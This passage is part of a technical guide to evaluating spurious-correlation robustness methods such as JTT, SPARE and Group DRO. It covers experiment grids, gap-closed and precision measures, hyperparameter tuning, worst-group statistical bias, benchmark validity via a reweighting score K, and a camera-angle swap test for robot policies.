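Changing one condition at a time requires 13 settings, made up of the base and three harder levels of each of the four conditions. Combining the conditions in pairs, with one harder level of each, adds six more. Each of the six methods needs 21 runs per setting, 16 to try different hyperparameter combinations and five more of the best one, for a total of 19 × 6 × 21 = 2,394 training runs. A full grid of all four conditions would take 32,256.

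Testing pairs of conditions matters because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose 10% noise alone lowers a method's worst-group accuracy by 8 points, and cutting the minority group to 50 images alone lowers it by 10. A loss of about 18 points from both together would suggest that they act separately, while a loss of 35 would mean that each makes the other's effect worse.

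For JTT, noise and scarcity should interact strongly. At 1% noise, about 100 of the 10,000 images have wrong labels. That is a fifth of the number of minority images if there are 500 of them, but twice the number if there are only 50, so JTT could tolerate this noise rate in the first case and fail badly in the second. Variety and scarcity should also interact. If 50 minority images fall at random across 40 species, about 28% of the species will have no counterexample.

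### Two measures that locate the failing step

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across these settings because some settings are harder for every method. A better measure is the share of the available improvement that a method achieves. With ERM as the floor and a method given the true group labels as the ceiling, and A for worst-group accuracy, the share of the gap closed is

$$\frac{A_{\text{method}}-A_{\text{ERM}}}{A_{\text{true groups}}-A_{\text{ERM}}}$$

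It is 0 for a method that does no better than ERM, 1 for one that matches the ceiling, and negative for one that does harm. The results of Joshi and colleagues show how it works, with group balancing as the ceiling:

| Dataset | ERM | Group balancing | JTT | Gap closed | SPARE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 80.1% | 88.1% | 83.1% | 38% | 91.6% | 144% |
| UrbanCars | 56.8% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 44% | 80.5% | 92% |
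| SpuCoAnimals | 39.0% | 69.9% | 57.4% | 60% | 61.6% | 73% |

The 144% means the ceiling is not an upper limit. SPARE uses a different weighting scheme from group balancing, and on Waterbirds it worked better even with inferred groups. The best ceiling for a group-inference method is therefore its own second stage run with the true groups instead of the inferred ones, so that only the inference step differs.

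The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. JTT's accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across runs, and a change of that size moves its share by 44 percentage points. When the gap is below about 10 points, the three accuracies are more informative than the ratio.

The second measure is the precision of the inferred minority group:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true minority examples in the inferred group}}{\text{all examples in the inferred group}}$$

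The baseline for precision is the minority's share of the data. In the base setting, a random selection would have a precision of 5%. Recall, the share of the true minority that the method finds, is also worth recording because a method can achieve high precision by selecting only a few examples.

| | High precision | Low precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Most of the gap closed** | Both steps work | The gain comes from something else, such as better class balance |
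| **Little of the gap closed** | Retraining fails, or recall is too low | Group inference fails |

JTT's results on SpuCoSun illustrate the bottom right cell. JTT closed 98% of the gap when the spurious feature was fast to learn but only 65% when it was slow, and the inferred groups were also less accurate in the slow version. On Waterbirds, by contrast, Liu and colleagues' error set included many waterbirds on water, which helped by balancing the classes.

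Low precision and a small share do not prove that inference is the only problem. Running the second stage with the true groups shows whether it is. If accuracy rises to the level of the best group-label method, the problem was inference. If accuracy stays low, the second stage is also a problem, perhaps because the network memorizes the few minority examples. When even the best group-label method does poorly, the user can train on data without the correlation. High accuracy on that data points to too few counterexamples in the original data, while low accuracy means that the classes themselves are hard.

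Methods that do not infer groups need a different intermediate check. For last-layer retraining, the user can fit the final layer on a very large balanced set to test whether the frozen features contain the core feature in usable form. For concept erasure, the user can compare how accurately a new classifier recognizes the birds within one patch type before and after the edit.

Worst-group accuracy should not be the only outcome measured. In SubpopBench, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. Model A detects 50% of the sick patients and correctly clears 98% of the healthy ones, while for model B both rates are 80%. If the sick and the healthy are the two groups, worst-group accuracy is 50% for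 model A and 80% for model B. But 74% of model A's positive results are correct, compared with 31% of model B's.

### Choosing hyperparameters

A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Joshi and colleagues tried a range of hyperparameters for each method, using the recommended ranges on existing datasets. Across the datasets, worst-group accuracy was over 70% lower, in relative terms, with the worst combination than with the best. A method that scores 90% with good settings could score 27% or less with bad ones. The differences were larger on datasets with more groups or classes.

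Inadequate tuning also explained part of the poor performance previously reported with two shortcuts. Joshi and colleagues sampled 16 hyperparameter combinations for each method on UrbanCars and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This improved on the results that Li, Evtimov and colleagues had published by 23% on average and by up to 37%. However, the validation set had labels for both shortcuts, so a user who knew about only one could not have tuned the methods this way.

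Tuning takes about 100 times as much compute for group inference as for other methods, because each combination of settings requires inferring the groups, retraining and evaluating the result. Joshi and colleagues propose stopping after the inference step. They use the method to sort a group-labelled validation set into majority and minority, and keep the settings that do this most accurately. This accuracy correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy, though somewhat less for SPARE. Their validation sets have balanced groups. If 95% of the examples were in the majority, assigning every example to the majority would be 95% accurate, so precision and recall would be safer measures for skewed sets.

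Both procedures need group labels for validation. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without them. For each of several validation measures, they stopped training where the measure was best and compared the model's worst-group test accuracy with its accuracy at the best possible stopping point. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points, and the last column covers six datasets.

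| Validation measure | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Using worst-class accuracy requires only ordinary labels and reduces performance only slightly on average, so it is a usable criterion without group labels. But the benefit comes mostly from datasets with a rare class, where a model can neglect that class and still have high overall accuracy. MetaShift is the only one of the six datasets whose sole shift is a spurious correlation, and the choice of measure made almost no difference there.

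On the official Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds, worst-class accuracy would expose a classifier that uses only the background. It would not do so on validation data with the same skew as the training set. A user whose only validation data are a random sample of skewed training data should therefore label some of those images by group. Labeling 119 images, which was enough to tune JTT on Waterbirds, would take little time.

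In the worked design, the user can tune each method once, at the base level, or again at every level. Tuning once shows how the method performs when conditions get worse without anyone noticing. Retuning shows how well it can perform at each level. If the method does well only with retuning, it can handle the condition but is sensitive to its settings.

### Large learning rates and the ERM baseline

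A high learning rate can provide some robustness to spurious correlations without any special method. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks at a range of learning rates, which set the size of each training step. On several synthetic datasets, such as coloured digits and pairs of digits, higher rates improved accuracy on test data without the correlation. They also raised the worst-group accuracy of a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. When the researchers considered robustness and compressibility together, the effect of the learning rate matched or exceeded that of batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two specialized training procedures.

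Their explanation starts early in training, when the network follows the spurious feature and misclassifies the minority. A high learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in these mistakes. The cross-entropy loss rises steeply for confident mistakes and almost vanishes for confident correct answers. If the network prefers the class that the spurious feature suggests by a log-odds of m, the losses are

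$$\ell_{\text{minority}}=\ln(1+e^{m}),\qquad \ell_{\text{majority}}=\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

When minority examples make up 5% of the data, they supply 47% of the total loss when m is 2 and 99% when m is 6. This pushes the network strongly away from the spurious feature, as giving the minority examples extra weight would. In the experiments, minority examples' peak share of the loss during training correlated very strongly with final accuracy on unbiased data.

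Barsbey and colleagues mostly trained until the network fitted all the training data, and they raised the learning rate only until training began to fail. Their main comparisons do not include Group DRO or JTT, so it is unclear how much of the gap a high learning rate can close. With noisy labels, a high learning rate may also emphasize the wrong examples, much as JTT does, because a mislabelled majority image is a confident mistake too. The main experiments did not test this.

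The ERM baseline should therefore get the same care as any new method. Its reported worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varies widely, even though all these studies used a ResNet-50:

| Study | ERM, worst group | How the researchers chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 60.0% | Standard settings |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | 69.1% | 16 combinations, no group labels |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 16 combinations, group labels for validation |
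| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 50 combinations, group labels for validation |

The 25-point range is larger than most of the gains that papers report for new methods. The choice of ERM baseline also changes how much of the gap to Group DRO a method closes. JTT's published score of 86.7% closes 75% of the gap between Liu and colleagues' ERM result of 72.6% and a Group DRO score of 91.4%. With ERM at 85.5%, the same JTT score closes only 20% of the gap.

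In a fair comparison, ERM and the new method get the same number of trials, the same validation data, and the same selection rule. The trials should include different weight penalties and stopping times, and learning rates up to the point where training becomes unstable. If the new method's best settings include an unusual learning rate or penalty, the user should also run ERM with exactly those values. Otherwise, the gain may come from the setting rather than the method.

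### Statistical uncertainty

The size of the worst test group limits what any comparison can show. For an accuracy near 70%, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 50% to 84% with 25 images and from 66% to 74% with 600, which is about the size of the waterbirds-on-land group in the Waterbirds test set.

Even 600 images are often too few to compare two good methods. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, a user needs about 1,250 images per model if each model has its own test set. Testing both models on the same images requires fewer, because only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison. If one model alone is right on 10% of the images and the other alone on 5%, about 470 images are enough.

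Worst-group accuracy has a further problem. The lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be too low, because it is usually the one with the worst luck. Suppose every group has a true accuracy of 70%. Using a normal approximation, the measured worst-group accuracy will on average fall below that by:

| Number of groups | 25 images per group | 600 images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 points | 1.9 points |
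| 8 | 13.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 16 | 16.2 points | 3.3 points |

This bias makes datasets with many groups look harder than they are. SpuCoSun has 4,012 test images in 16 groups, or about 250 per group, so chance could account for up to 5 of the 15 points between average and worst-group accuracy there. The bias can also make a method's improvement over ERM look smaller than it is. Under ERM, one group is often far worse than the rest, so the measured worst-group accuracy is nearly unbiased. When a method makes all groups equally accurate, the bias is larger.

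To avoid the problem, the user can identify the worst group on one half of the test data and measure its accuracy on the other half. In the worked design, the average accuracy over the two minority groups is another good choice, because the user knows in advance which groups should have lower accuracy.

Tuning introduces the opposite bias. If 16 combinations of settings are equally good and the worst validation group has 25 images, the best validation score will be about 16 points too high on average. The user should therefore never report the winning combination's validation score as its result.

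Results also vary between training runs. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side, compared with 1.2 for five runs and 0.7 for ten. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 69.1% for ERM on Waterbirds, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points over three runs. That mean is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, so their 71.2% for JTT is not evidence that JTT improves on ERM.

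More runs do not make up for a small test group, because every run uses the same test images. Runs should differ in more than the network's random starting weights. Wiles and colleagues drew a new set of rare examples for each seed, which is important when only 10 or 50 training images break the correlation and the result depends on which ones they are. Using the same draws for every method makes the comparisons more precise.

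### Matching a benchmark to one's own data

A user who cannot run such a test has to rely on published benchmarks, which often rank methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared eight benchmarks and 22 methods. In the SubpopBench results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++.

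One paper proposes three requirements for a valid benchmark. ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should rank methods much as other benchmarks of similar difficulty do. ImageNetBG failed all three. ERM was about equally accurate in every group, and most methods had similar scores. MultiNLI met the first two requirements, but its rankings agreed no more with those of similar benchmarks than with those of dissimilar ones.

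To measure similarity, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once by ERM and once with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

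K is high when reweighting helps the worst group a lot, which suggests that the spurious correlation is the main difficulty. It was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 0.18 for MetaShift and −0.47 for NICO++. Unlike mutual information, K also depends on how easily the network can learn the two features. In Waterbirds, K fell when the researchers added noise to the backgrounds and rose when they added it to the birds.

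For choosing a method, their recipe is:

1. Calculate K for one's own data.
2. Find the valid benchmark with the closest K.
3. Use the method that did best on that benchmark.

The recipe was tested on eight datasets against two simpler rules. The first rule picks the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was Group DRO. The second picks the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling. The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including one tie with resampling.

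Where the recipe won, it beat the next best rule by at most 1.1 points, while on MetaShift it scored 7.7 points below resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.8% with the recipe, 72.3% with resampling on every dataset and 71.5% with Group DRO on every dataset. The evidence therefore supports ignoring invalid benchmarks more than it supports matching by K.

Computing K requires group labels, and its values are not comparable between an image network and a text network. Because K is a single number, two datasets can have the same K but differ in label noise or in the variety of their classes. A reasonable use of K is to adjust the strength of the patch in the constructed data until its K is close to that of the real data, then vary the other conditions.

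### A swap test for robots

The same approach works outside classification. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied it to robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper used an existing diagnostic based on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The training data showed five tasks only from camera angles between 10° and 25° and five others only from 55° to 70°, so the camera angle was a spurious feature that predicted a task's group.

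At test time, the researchers swapped the camera angles, so each task appeared from the other group's angle. They recorded how often the policy completed the instructed task and how often it instead carried out a task tied to the camera angle, a rate they call the shortcut degree. They also tested a middle angle that neither group had in training.

| Policy | Training angles | Middle angle | Swapped angles | Shortcut degree |
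|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Base policy with augmented data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| New method (DILL) | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

Under swapped angles, the base policy never completed the requested task, and 73% of the time it carried out a task tied to the view instead. Success rates alone could not have shown this, because a policy that could not act from an unfamiliar view might also have scored zero. Such a policy may need more views, but this one could already perform movements from the swapped angles and chose the wrong task.

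With two classes, every error on a minority image is a prediction of the class linked to the spurious feature, so a classification test needs no separate measure of shortcut use. With more classes, the user should count how many errors go to the linked class. A high count suggests reliance on the spurious feature, while errors spread over the other classes suggest that the images are hard for another reason.

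Augmenting the data with more varied views and backgrounds hardly reduced the shortcut. DILL trains the policy to predict a representation of the next moments that stays the same when the view or background changes. It nearly eliminated the shortcut, with little loss of performance on the training angles. The percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 trials per condition. In that case, the base policy's true success rate under swapped angles could be as high as 7%, and the confidence interval around DILL's 58% would run from 44% to 71%.

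Kim and colleagues repeated the swap on a physical robot, linking the colour of the target object to the camera position during training. With the links swapped, the base policy followed the instruction 29.7% of the time and did the task tied to the view 47.2% of the time. DILL followed the instruction 80.2% of the time and never did the task tied to the view. A simpler version, representing the present instead of the future, did about as well at 83.3%, so on the real robot the benefit seems to have come from ignoring the view rather than from predicting the future.
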